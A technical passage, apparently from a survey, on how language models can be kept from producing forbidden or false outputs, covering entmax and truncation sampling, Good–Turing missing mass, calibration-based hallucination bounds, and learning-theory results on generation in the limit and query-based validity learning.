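Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, trained language models with entmax, a family of functions that runs from softmax (α = 1) to sparsemax (α = 2) and beyond. The training loss stays finite when the correct word has zero probability, so the model can learn from the data which words to exclude. On Wikipedia text, an entmax version of GPT-2 with α = 1.2 gave nonzero probability to an average of 2,532 of the 50,257 tokens at each step, ranging from 1 to 28,364 depending on context. *Speeding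 Up Entmax* (2021) notes that such functions are much slower than softmax for vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and proposes a faster sparse alternative.

Ordinary test loss is useless for a model that assigns exact zeros, because a single zero on a word in the test data makes the loss infinite. Martins and colleagues avoided this by adding a small constant to every probability before scoring. On this measure, entmax predicted the Wikipedia text about as well as softmax did, so it lost little coverage. But the zeros fall on words that are implausible in context under the model, and the training loss contains no information about which plausible words are forbidden.

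### What truncation removes

Most developers keep softmax and remove the low-probability tail when they sample. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Other methods discard every token below a probability threshold. In each case, the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

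Hewitt and colleagues describe truncation as desmoothing, an attempt to recover the support of the true distribution. In their mixture, a word that the true distribution never produces has a probability of at most about (1 − λ)/V. With λ = 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000, this is 4 × 10⁻⁶, and a threshold at that level would remove every such word. The estimate assumes that the noise is nearly uniform, but it isn't always. After "Taylor", GPT-2 gives the fragment "Sw" a probability of 0.2%. Finlayson and colleagues consider this continuation questionable and suggest that its probability is high because the model represents it much like "Swift".

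Finlayson and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't assume uniform noise. If the model never understates a token's log probability by more than *a* nats, each token loses at most a fraction 1 − e^(−*a*) of its true probability. Any probability that one token gains must come from the others, so no token can gain more than 1 − e^(−*a*). Discarding every token at or below that threshold therefore removes all tokens whose true probability is zero.

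The guarantee is too demanding for the thresholds people use. If a model understates some token's probability by 10%, the threshold must be 0.1. After "The", GPT-2's most likely next word, "first", has a probability of only 1.3%, so this threshold would leave nothing to sample. A typical threshold of 0.0003 is safe only if the model never understates a probability by more than 0.03%. Truncation at such thresholds improves the text, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

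Truncation also removes permitted strings. GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 allows only that word. After "My name" it allows only "is", which excludes "My name was" and "My name's". In the tables of Finlayson and colleagues, every standard method removes "Glover" after "Donald" and "Hanson" after "Taylor". Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation can stop models from discussing names and topics that are already rare, and say it is very hard to work out which kinds of sequence it rules out.

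*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this loss by the exclusion rate, the share of tokens in human text that a truncation rule makes unreachable. Even a low rate per token excludes many long texts. If a rule excludes 1% of the tokens people write, and the exclusions are independent, a sampler can reach about 37% of 100-token human passages but only 0.004% of 1,000-token passages.

If a bad token ranks above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad token and keep the good one. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) treats this error as a limit of the trained model that truncation can't fix. Finlayson and colleagues get around it in some cases by using the structure of the output layer. GPT-2 computes its 50,257 token scores from an internal vector of at most 1,600 numbers, so it can't represent every distribution over tokens. If training has minimised the log loss,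 the true distribution satisfies certain linear equations that the model's distribution also satisfies. Their method keeps a token only if it has positive probability under every distribution that satisfies these equations and is close enough to the model's. After "Taylor", this removes "Sw" and keeps "Hanson", although the model gives "Hanson" a lower probability. The full calculation takes over a minute per token, so they use an approximation that takes about a second. People only narrowly preferred the resulting text.

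All these methods remove tokens that are unlikely in context. In the dosage example, "50" may be very likely after "Take", because other drugs come in 50 mg doses. A false statement can consist entirely of likely tokens, so truncation may fail to remove it, and may even make it more probable when the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities.

### Missing mass

How much probability a model should give to statements it has never seen depends on how often the source produces new ones. The missing mass is the true total probability of all outputs that don't occur in the training sample. In the Montreal survey, it was 21.8%.

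The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of all outputs missing from a sample as the fraction of the sample made up of outputs that occur exactly once. Suppose a sample of ten statements contains A three times, B and C twice each, and D, E and F once each. Three of the ten occur only once, so the method gives about a 30% chance that the next statement will be new.

The estimate works because an output with probability x occurs exactly once in n draws with probability n·x·(1 − x)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives x·(1 − x)^(n−1), which is also the chance that the output is absent from the first n − 1 draws and appears in the nth. Summing over all outputs shows that the expected share of singletons equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. The error is of order 1/√n for any distribution, so with a million examples the estimate is usually off by well under a percentage point.

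### Calibration and false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) use missing mass to derive a minimum rate of false statements. Their typical example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where and when. Such facts are arbitrary because no rule connects one person's lunch with another's. They assume that the training data contain only true statements and that the model generates statements without a prompt.

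In the notation of Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ p(U) − Mis(g, p) − K(n + 1)/(δ|U|).

Here g is the model's distribution over statements, and H is the set of all false statements, so g(H) is the forbidden mass when the forbidden region is H. U is the set of statements absent from the training data, |U| is their number, and p(U) is the missing mass. n is the number of training statements, and K is an upper limit on the number of true statements in the world.

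Mis(g, p) measures how far the model g is from being calibrated to the true distribution p. If the model is calibrated, the statements to which it gives the same probability, say 10⁻⁴, have true probabilities that average 10⁻⁴. Replacing each statement's true probability with the average for its group gives a new distribution. Mis(g, p) is the largest difference between the probabilities that this distribution and g give to the same set of statements. It can be zero for a poor model, such as one that gives every statement the same probability.

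The theorem also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Calibration keeps the model's total probability on unseen statements close to p(U). At most K of those statements are true, and the training data don't distinguish them from the false ones, so on average at most a fraction K/|U| of that probability falls on true statements. The last term in the bound allows for this fraction and for probability that a calibrated model can shift from unseen statements to seen ones.

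Suppose there are 10⁸ true statements, a million training statements and 10²⁰ unseen statements. For 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the last term is 0.0001. If the missing mass is 0.2 and the miscalibration is 0.05, at least 15% of the model's statements are false.

The bound is useful only if true statements are extremely rare. For birthdays, about one in 365 possible statements is true, and with 1,000 training statements the last term is far above 1, so the bound is vacuous. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version in which the last term is 2K/(δ|U|), which doesn't grow with n. This version also assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected probability under p. For birthdays at 99% confidence, its last term is still about 0.55.

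They also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. A model can spread a probability equal to the Good–Turing estimate evenly over all unseen statements and the remaining probability evenly over the seen ones. With high probability this model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements is no higher than the estimate.

A model can have a much lower rate if it gives up calibration. Suppose the missing mass is 0.2, and a developer reduces the model's total probability on unseen statements from 0.2 to 10⁻¹², leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. The forbidden mass is then at most 10⁻¹², and the average log loss rises by

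0.2·log(0.2/10⁻¹²) + 0.8·log(0.8),

or about 5 nats per statement. A developer who selects models by test loss would never accept this, but someone who mainly needs to avoid false statements might. The model also almost stops producing true statements that it hasn't seen, although it had no means of finding them except by luck.

### Models that can decline to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theory to questions and to the answer "I don't know". They start from a simpler problem, in which a classifier has to decide whether a given string is valid. Half the test strings are valid examples from the source, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the classifier by labelling a string valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

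error rate of the generator ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − calibration gap,

where |V| is now the number of valid strings. The calibration gap is the difference between the model and the source in the total probability of the strings labelled valid. It is a weaker measure than Mis(g, p), because it compares the two at a single threshold.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why ordinary training makes this gap small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the strings labelled valid by a common factor, then rescale the whole distribution to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the log loss changes with the factor at a rate equal in size to the gap. If the gap is not zero, some other factor would give a lower loss, so training tends to remove the gap. The same log loss that makes a density model generalize therefore also pushes it toward calibration.

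For arbitrary facts, they assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The training data contain either the correct answer or "I don't know". They then count the questions that have an actual answer exactly once in the data. With N training examples, the singleton rate is this count divided by N. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

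singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6·log N)/√N − calibration gap,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays |E| is 364, so the second term is only about 0.005. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum error rate is about 18%, less the calibration gap. The assumption that answers are independent makes the bound useful for birthdays, where the bounds of Kalai and Vempala were weak or empty.

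A model can put the probability that would otherwise go to guesses on a permitted string, "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated and has a high log loss because the source answers many of the questions that the system leaves unanswered. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are trained to match the distribution of text and not yet adjusted for other goals.

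"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that training after pretraining often rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and up to a tenth of the answers can still be wrong. Lowering that limit to 10⁻¹² would require a penalty of about a trillion points, and the model's confidence would have to be accurate at that level.

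### When every new statement is a risk

Das and Srivastava ask whether a model could avoid false statements by being miscalibrated in some other way. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to U, the set of statements outside its training data, so that g(U) > 0. Assuming that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they show that an innovating model, calibrated or not, gives some probability to false statements with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. This follows because any unseen statement to which the model gives positive probability has at most a K/|U| chance of being true.

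This result shows only that the forbidden mass is above zero, and a model with g(U) = 10⁻¹⁵ meets the condition. Two further bounds concern the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U)·(1 − K/(δ|U|)),

for any δ between K/|U| and 1. With the higher probability 1 − K/|U|,

g(H) ≥ g(U)/(K + 1).

With 10⁸ true statements, 10²⁰ unseen statements and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first bound implies that at least 99.9999% of the probability on new statements falls on false ones. The second bound holds except with probability 10⁻¹², but it guarantees only about a hundred-millionth of g(U).

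The relation between innovation and missing mass is also loose. Das and Srivastava prove that a perfectly calibrated model has g(U) ≥ p(U)/(K + 1), without the extra assumption about equal expected probabilities. For a missing mass of 0.2 and 10⁸ true statements, the minimum is 2 × 10⁻⁹. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's corresponding bound, it doesn't become vacuous as the training set grows, but it allows a much lower rate.

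If all the training statements are true, every false statement is new, so g(U) is also an upper limit on g(H). A developer can easily estimate g(U) by checking the model's samples against the training data. A model whose samples are all copies would make no false statements, but it would hardly generalize at all.

Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on made-up biographical records, and the rate of new records exactly equalled the rate of false ones. They then trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each output could be a review. The rate of new outputs closely tracked the rate of rejected outputs. N-gram models write badly when they aren't copying, so the judges may have rejected new outputs more because the models were weak than because the outputs were new. A competent writer can produce a new review that any judge would accept. Das and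 Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

### Which forbidden strings the theorems cover

The assumption behind these theorems excludes the kind of generalization that makes density models useful. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the training data contain no information about which new statements are permitted, and a model can only copy or guess. The assumption fits facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but it fits arithmetic poorly, because someone who has learned the rule can write a true inequality that nobody has written before. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts from their theorem and say there is no statistical reason for models to get them wrong.

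The theorems also bound only the total probability of all false statements, not the probability of a forbidden set that makes up part of them. Suppose a model of lunches must never produce a sentence containing the word "cyanide", and the source never does. Removing all such sentences from the model and rescaling the rest improves the fit to the source and makes q(B) exactly zero, but the model may still get 15% of its lunches wrong. Kalai and Vempala's relaxed assumption allows for this case because it limits only how far an unseen statement's chance of being true can exceed the average. Some statements can therefore have no chance of being true, and the theorem still holds for the total.

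So the theorems set no lower bound on the probability a model gives to forbidden strings it can recognise. The table shows how this applies to several kinds of content.

| Forbidden content | What determines whether a string is forbidden | Do the theorems force probability onto it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and false sums | A general rule | No |
| Passages from a list of banned texts | Comparison with the list | No |
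| Wrong birthdays and invented lunches | Facts missing from the training data | Yes, if the model is calibrated |
| Wrong answers to "What does this encrypted message say?" | A computation too hard to carry out | Yes, if the model is calibrated |
| Working recipes for a nerve agent | The meaning of the text and some chemistry | No, because they are true |

The last row differs because a working recipe isn't a false statement. If the source contains such recipes, a calibrated model produces them as often as the source does. If the source contains none, the theorems give no reason to expect the model to invent them. Recognising a recipe that works may take knowledge of chemistry that the model lacks, but recognising an attempt at one is easier. A developer can therefore forbid all attempts, including those that would fail.

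The same approach works for birthdays. A model can't identify the right date for someone whose birthday isn't in the training data, but it can detect that the birthday is missing. If the developer forbids every specific date for such people, the forbidden set becomes recognisable. This also forbids the one correct date for each person, and together those correct dates make up the whole missing mass for birthdays. How much this loss matters depends on whether the correct strings had any value when the model could produce them only by guessing.

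A model can fail to follow a rule even when the rule is trivial to recognise. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model assigns the same probabilities to the next word in each. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only possible answers, any trigram model is wrong at least half the time.

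Under the classification bound, a classifier that makes many errors implies a generator that makes many errors, but a good classifier doesn't imply a good generator. The test errors are also drawn uniformly from all possible errors, and few of those closely resemble permitted strings, so a classifier could do very well on this test and still miss every dose that is ten times too high.

For drug doses, the rule may be one that a pharmacist would recognise but that the training text does not contain. Learning theorists study whether a learner can find such a rule from permitted examples alone or also needs to see forbidden ones. One version of this problem is called generation in the limit.

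## Learning the boundary from permitted and forbidden examples

### Valid outputs from permitted examples alone

Generation in the limit is a game between a learner and an adversary. Both start with the same list of candidate languages, where a language is a set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target and shows its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes them all. After each string, the learner must output a string the adversary hasn't shown yet, and it gets no feedback on whether that output is in the target. As *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the problem is interesting only if every candidate is infinite. Otherwise the adversary could show every string in the target, leaving the learner no correct output. The learner succeeds if, from some finite step onward, all its outputs are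 in the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Whole numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose every even number and the first k odd numbers are permitted, for some unknown k. Call this language L_k, so that L₃ contains 1, 3, 5 and all the even numbers. The list also includes L∞, which contains every positive whole number. The numbers missing from L₃ are gaps in the sense used so far, since each one, such as 7, has two permitted neighbours.

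*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the algorithm, which at step n considers only the first n candidates and drops any that lack a string already shown. From the rest it builds a chain in which each language lies inside the one before, and it outputs a new string from the smallest. The target eventually joins the chain permanently, and every language after it is a subset of it, so the outputs are then valid. With the list in the order L∞, L₁, L₂, … and the examples 1, 2 and 3, the chain is L∞ followed by L₂, because L₁ lacks 3 and the later candidates are larger than L₂. The new numbers in L₂ are the even numbers from 4 upward, which are permitted whatever the target is.

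The learner therefore avoids the forbidden odd numbers without knowing where they start. But if the target is L∞, it also avoids permitted odd numbers forever. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that the loss is worse in other families, where the algorithm's outputs can make up a vanishing share of the target. The paper also describes a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that covers at least half of the target for any countable list. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may show the other half before the learner produces it.

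### Why breadth and validity conflict

To achieve breadth in this family, a learner must determine which odd numbers are permitted. Suppose its model must eventually be able to produce exactly the unseen members of the target. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the model covers all the remaining numbers, as it must if the target is L∞. If this happens after 9, the adversary then shows only even numbers, as if the target were L₅, until the model excludes the odd numbers from 11 up. Then it shows 11 and continues as if the target were L∞, repeating the switch each time the model adjusts. If the model ever stops adjusting, it is wrong about the current target. If it keeps adjusting, the adversary eventually shows every number, so the target is L∞, and the model has wrongly excluded permitted numbers infinitely often.

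Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a much more general result for training examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution whose support is the target. They call a learner consistent if, as the sample grows, the chance that its model can produce anything outside the target (or repeat a training example) tends to zero. A learner has breadth if the chance that its model can produce every unseen string in the target tends to one. For most interesting collections of languages, no learner has both properties if a program can decide whether its model can produce a given string. Every model that writes one token at a time meets this condition, even if it calls other software between tokens.

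Their proof shows that such a learner could also identify the target, which is a harder problem. If the model's support matches the target, one can go through the candidates in order and pick the first that agrees with the model (plus the training examples) on the first n strings. Each wrong candidate before the target differs from it somewhere, so a large enough n rules it out. But Gold showed in 1967 that identification from positive examples is impossible in general, and Angluin later determined exactly which collections allow it. A collection is identifiable only if every language in it has a finite set of telltale strings that no smaller candidate fully contains. L∞ has no such set, because any finite set of numbers fits inside some L_k.

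Kalavasis and colleagues show that if identification is impossible against an adversary, it is also impossible with random examples. This needs a separate proof because random data may make other impossible problems possible. If a learner's chance of error settled below one half, they could combine its runs on separate batches of data so that the chance of error fell almost exponentially. The combined learner would then make only finitely many errors. This contradicts their proof that, on a collection that isn't identifiable, any learner can face a target on which it errs infinitely often with probability at least 1/3.

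Kalavasis and colleagues studied two weaker versions of the breadth requirement. One lets the model miss any finite number of permitted strings. The other lets it both miss permitted strings and include forbidden ones, as long as its support stays closer to the target than to any other candidate. Neither version can be met for collections that aren't identifiable if the model's support must eventually stop changing. If breadth isn't required at all, the chance of an invalid model can fall exponentially with the number of examples. But the constants in that rate depend on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use it to choose a sample size.

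All of these results count a model as invalid if it gives any forbidden string positive probability, so every softmax model fails. The weaker requirement q(B) ≤ ε doesn't conflict with breadth in the same way. For example, a model could output only even numbers, except that with probability 10⁻¹² it draws from a distribution that covers all positive whole numbers. It could then produce every permitted number, with a forbidden mass of at most 10⁻¹². But the odd numbers together would get less than 10⁻¹² of its probability. If the source gives them 20%, the model's average log loss is about 5 nats higher than necessary, the same excess as for the uncalibrated model of true and false statements described above. Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open question how much of the target's probability a model has to miss for a given rate of invalid output.

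### What a forbidden example adds

A single forbidden example can rule out L∞, which no number of permitted examples can do. If the learner sees that 5 is permitted, it can rule out L₁ and L₂, but infinitely many candidates remain. If it sees instead that 9 is forbidden, it can rule out L∞ and every L_k from L₅ up, so only four remain. If it sees that 5 is permitted and 7 is forbidden, only L₃ remains.

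Gold's result for this setting covers every countable collection. The learner picks the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. If every string eventually appears with a correct label, each wrong candidate ahead of the target eventually contradicts a label. Kalavasis and colleagues turn this into a learner that has both validity and breadth and whose error falls exponentially. They take this as theoretical support for giving language models feedback after pretraining, where people mark outputs as bad.

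Requiring every string to eventually get a label is a strong condition. A list of banned outputs never covers everything forbidden, and people who label outputs see only what the model produces.

### A harmful language alongside the target

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, study what happens when the negative examples are incomplete. An adversary picks a target language K and a harmful language H, and shows strings from both, each labeled with the language it came from. A string can be in both languages, and its harmful label may appear long after its first label. Strings outside both languages never appear. The learner must eventually output only new strings that are in K and not in H. If only finitely many such strings exist, it must instead output a special symbol that means "no safe output".

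They argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. If a safe generator existed, one could give it candidate Lᵢ as the target and Lⱼ as the harmful language, and see whether it finds anything in Lᵢ that is outside Lⱼ. Doing this for every pair sorts the candidates by inclusion, and the learner then names the smallest candidate that fits the data. This last step fails in the hard cases because it requires the data to eventually rule out every candidate smaller than the target. If the target is L∞, that never happens, because some L_k with a larger k still fits.

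The conclusion still holds, and a direct argument shows that it doesn't depend on the special symbol. Let K be one of the languages above, and let H be either all the even numbers or, for some k, the even numbers not divisible by 2^(k+1). Suppose the adversary has shown the odd numbers up to 9 as members of K and the even numbers up to 50 as harmful. If K is L∞ and H is all the even numbers, only odd numbers are safe. But the examples also fit L₅ with the even numbers not divisible by 64, and then the only new safe outputs are multiples of 64. The adversary continues with this second pair until the learner outputs a multiple of 64, then labels more even numbers as harmful, shows more odd numbers as permitted, and repeats this with a larger k. Either the learner fails on one of these smaller pairs, or it keeps producing harmful numbers forever, even though there are infinitely many safe odd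 numbers.

Requiring the special symbol makes the task harder. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that even with complete descriptions of K and H, no program can always decide whether K contains a string outside H. They also construct collections on which every learner fails even with an oracle that decides this for any pair of candidates. In those collections, the examples keep suggesting that safe outputs exist when none do. A deployed system could refuse whenever it is in doubt, but the definition rules this out, because a learner that refuses forever fails if there are infinitely many safe strings.

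The infinite list of candidates is a much bigger obstacle to identification than the adversary's freedom to order the examples, since identification is also impossible with random examples. With a finite list, finitely many examples rule out every candidate that lacks some string of the true language, and the smallest remaining candidates for K and H are the correct ones.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also identify two cases that are tractable even with infinite lists. In the first, every possible K has infinitely many strings outside every possible H, so the learner can pick a small candidate for K and a large one for H and still have strings left to output. In the second, K contains only finitely many harmful strings. The adversary eventually shows all of them, and the learner never repeats a string it has seen, so its later outputs from K are harmless. They note that a broad definition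 of harm can make the problem intractable, while a rule such as "all strings containing the word bomb" should be easy to follow.

### Counting mistakes along the way

A guarantee that mistakes eventually stop is weak if nobody knows when. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that for a finite list of candidates, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough to stop them, whatever the target and the order of the examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) gives upper bounds on that number for several kinds of formal language. Regular languages are those that an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string letter by letter, can recognise. For ten regular languages over a two-letter alphabet, each described by an automaton with five states, the bound is 2^(5¹⁰), a number with almost three million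 digits. If the automata never return to a state they have left, the bound falls to 2⁴¹, about 2.2 trillion. Allowing the learner five questions of the form "is this string in the target?" reduces it further to 2²¹, about 2.1 million. For context-free languages, which allow nested structure such as matching brackets, no program can compute a bound.

A learner can make far fewer mistakes than the number of steps it takes before its last mistake. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) prove in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that a learner with N candidates can keep its mistakes to at most log₂N, which is 19 for a million candidates. Their algorithm starts every candidate with a weight of 1 and always outputs the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the largest total weight. When the adversary shows the next string, candidates that lack it drop to zero, and candidates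 that contain it but not the learner's last output double in weight. The total weight never rises, because the learner chose the string with the most weight. Each mistake doubles the target's weight, which can't exceed the initial total of N.

If we pick one of T steps at random in advance and stop the learner there, the chance that its output at that step is forbidden is at most 19/T. Lowering this bound to one in a million takes 19 million examples. The bound also covers only one output, but a deployed model produces billions without seeing a new example and may repeat the same mistake.

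For an infinite list, Kleinberg and colleagues bound the number of mistakes by a multiple of log i if the target is the i-th candidate, but the last mistake comes later. Algorithms that match the best previous guarantees on when mistakes stop can make a number of mistakes proportional to i.

Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, show that the eventual guarantee may not limit a learner's mistakes by any fixed time. In one of their families, each language contains all but finitely many strings. The family is countable, so a learner can eventually stop making mistakes. Yet for any number of steps T, some target language fits all the examples but excludes all T of the learner's outputs.

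Their other example has the opposite property, in that no learner can guarantee that it will eventually stop making mistakes, but one can make its share of mistakes fall toward zero. The strings come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each block contains at most one forbidden string. A density model can simply spread its probability evenly over a block of a trillion strings, which keeps its forbidden mass to at most 10⁻¹² even though it has learned nothing about which string is forbidden.

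Panigrahi and colleagues allow a learner to keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. For every rate β above zero, such as one mistake in a million, they construct an uncountable collection for which β is the lowest long-run error rate any learner can guarantee. For other collections, any learner may face a target from which it never produces a correct string.

Tolerating some mistakes can also increase coverage. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) consider an adversary that permanently withholds part of the target. If it reveals only 1%, the best known guarantee for a learner that must eventually stop making mistakes is 0.5% coverage. A learner that may keep making mistakes forever, at a rate that tends to zero, can cover at least 99%. Mistakes at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would meet that condition, with about 30 in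 the first billion outputs. That would be acceptable if the mistakes were malformed sentences, but probably not if they were lethal doses.

### Asking which outputs are invalid

In these games the learner mostly takes the examples it is given. Hanneke and colleagues instead give it random samples from the true distribution p, all of them valid, and let it query an oracle about whether examples of its choice are valid. For mathematical formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the oracle could be the compiler. For medical advice it would probably be a doctor, so the number of queries matters.

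The learner also has a family Q of models. It aims to find a model that assigns a total probability of at most ε₂ to forbidden examples and whose loss is at most ε₁ above that of the best fully valid model in Q. The loss function is capped at M.

If the learner must return a member of Q, it may need a huge number of queries. Suppose each model in Q outputs 0 half the time and some other number i the rest of the time, with a different i for each model. The data are all zeros, and every nonzero number is invalid except one. The only valid model in Q is the one that outputs this number, and the learner can find it only by querying numbers one at a time. A learner allowed to return a model outside Q can return one that always outputs 0, which is valid and fits the data perfectly.

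The same thing can happen in a natural family of models. Hanneke and colleagues consider strings of d binary digits, and models that leave some positions free and set the rest to 0. A string is invalid if it has at least d/6 ones and any of them falls outside a hidden set of d/3 positions. The best valid model frees exactly the hidden positions. But each training example contains a single 1 and is valid whatever the hidden set is, so the examples don't help identify it. The proof uses e^(d/216) possible hidden sets, which overlap so little that each query rules out at most one. With d = 10,000, a 50% chance of finding the right set requires about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries.

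Their algorithm avoids this search by combining models. It works as follows:

1. Fit the model in Q that has the lowest loss on the data and gives no probability to any output already known to be invalid.
2. Draw a batch of outputs from this model and ask the oracle about each.
3. If all are valid, return the model. Otherwise add the invalid ones to the list and fit again.
4. If no model has passed after R rounds, pick one of the R models at random. Output its samples only if at least one later model could also produce them, and replace the others with a fixed valid output.

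The last step works because later models must avoid the invalid outputs found earlier. If an early model and a later one shared a substantial amount of invalid probability, the early model's batch would almost certainly have included an output from the shared part, and the algorithm would then have excluded the later model. So each later model shares less than ε₂/R of invalid probability with the early one, and the total over all later models is below ε₂. The step loses little valid probability, because at most one round is the last to support any given permitted output, and a randomly chosen round is that one with probability at most 1/R.

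The number of queries is of order M²·log|Q|/(ε₁²·ε₂), where |Q| is the number of models in the family. This is polynomial, compared with the exponential number the restricted learner needed, but it can still be very large.

### How many queries and examples

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, look for easier cases. In one of them the learner needs no queries at all, because Q contains the true distribution. A short calculation shows why maximum likelihood is then enough. Suppose a model q puts more than ε₂ of its probability on invalid outputs. Under p, the ratio q(x)/p(x) averages at most 1 − ε₂, because p never produces the outputs where q wastes its probability. Over n independent examples, the product of these ratios averages at most (1 − ε₂)ⁿ, so the chance that q fits the sample at least as well as p is also at most (1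 − ε₂)ⁿ. Adding up over all models in Q, the best-fitting model has a forbidden mass of at most ε₂, with probability 1 − δ, once

n ≥ log(|Q|/δ)/ε₂.

This result is better than the bound from excess loss because it doesn't require measuring how close the model's loss is to the entropy of the source. But it assumes that p is in Q, which a developer can't check. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, log|Q| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, so reaching a forbidden mass of 10⁻⁶ would take about 10¹⁶ examples. Rittler and Chaudhuri also prove that any learner restricted to Q can fail with probability at least 1/4 if it has no more than 1/(8ε₂) examples, which is 125 billion when ε₂ is 10⁻¹².

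In their other case the true distribution may be outside Q, but the boundary between valid and invalid outputs is fairly simple. They measure its complexity by the VC dimension D, the largest number of points that the possible boundaries can label in every combination. The learner fits a model by ordinary training, asks the oracle about a batch of the model's outputs, and trains a classifier on the answers together with the valid training examples. It then restricts the model to outputs that the classifier accepts. If every model in Q produces valid outputs at least a fraction γ of the time, the number of queries is of order

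(D·log(1/(γε₂)) + log(1/δ))/(γε₂).

The table compares these results for a family of a million models, with M = 10 nats, ε₁ = 0.1, D = 10, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The columns for the two query bounds are only rough estimates, because they use 1 for constants that are unstated.

| Forbidden mass | Examples needed if Q contains p | Queries, Hanneke and colleagues | Queries, Rittler and Chaudhuri | Clean samples to check a finished model |
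|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 18,000 | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 160,000 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 18 million | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 300 million | 3 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹² |

Assuming a simple boundary reduces the number of queries by a factor of several hundred. But answering 300 million queries at ten seconds each would still take one person 95 years of working day and night, so only an automatic oracle could do it. The counts in every column also grow at least in proportion to 1/ε₂.

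Well-chosen queries can do much better if the form of the boundary is known. In the two-interval example, suppose the developer knows that the forbidden region is a single interval, that 1 and 2 are permitted and that 1.5 is not. Repeatedly querying the midpoint of the range that could contain an end, starting with 1.25 for the lower end, locates each end to within 5 × 10⁻⁷ after 20 queries. A cautious model extends only as far as the last point that the oracle accepted, so q(B) = 0 even after a single query. Further queries only let the model cover more of the permitted strips. This works because the developer knows the shape of the forbidden region, but nobody knows the shape of the set of dangerous texts. Rittler and Chaudhuri note that such active learning can reduce the dependence on 1/ε₂ to a logarithm in favourable cases, although it is difficult to prove that a case is favourable.

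### Where the removed probability goes

Developers of large networks rarely impose the hard constraint in step 1 above. They more often lower the probability of each known forbidden example by adding a term to the training loss, and the result depends on the form of that term.

Suppose a forbidden token has probability b. Unlikelihood training adds the penalty −log(1 − b), whose gradient with respect to the token's score is proportional to b, so b falls more slowly as it shrinks. After t units of training b is roughly 1/t, and reaching 10⁻¹² would take on the order of a trillion units. Minimising log b directly keeps the gradient nearly constant, so b falls exponentially and reaches 10⁻¹² in fewer than 30 units. But log b has no lower limit, so training never settles and keeps changing the other scores too.

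With softmax, a step of size η that lowers log b reduces the forbidden token's score by η(1 − b) and raises every other token's score by η times that token's own probability, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 5 mg, but the model's most likely next token is "500" and its second most likely is "50". The developer's list of forbidden examples contains only "50". The table shows one step with η = 2, and the same step when the developer also raises the log probability of the permitted token "5" with equal weight.

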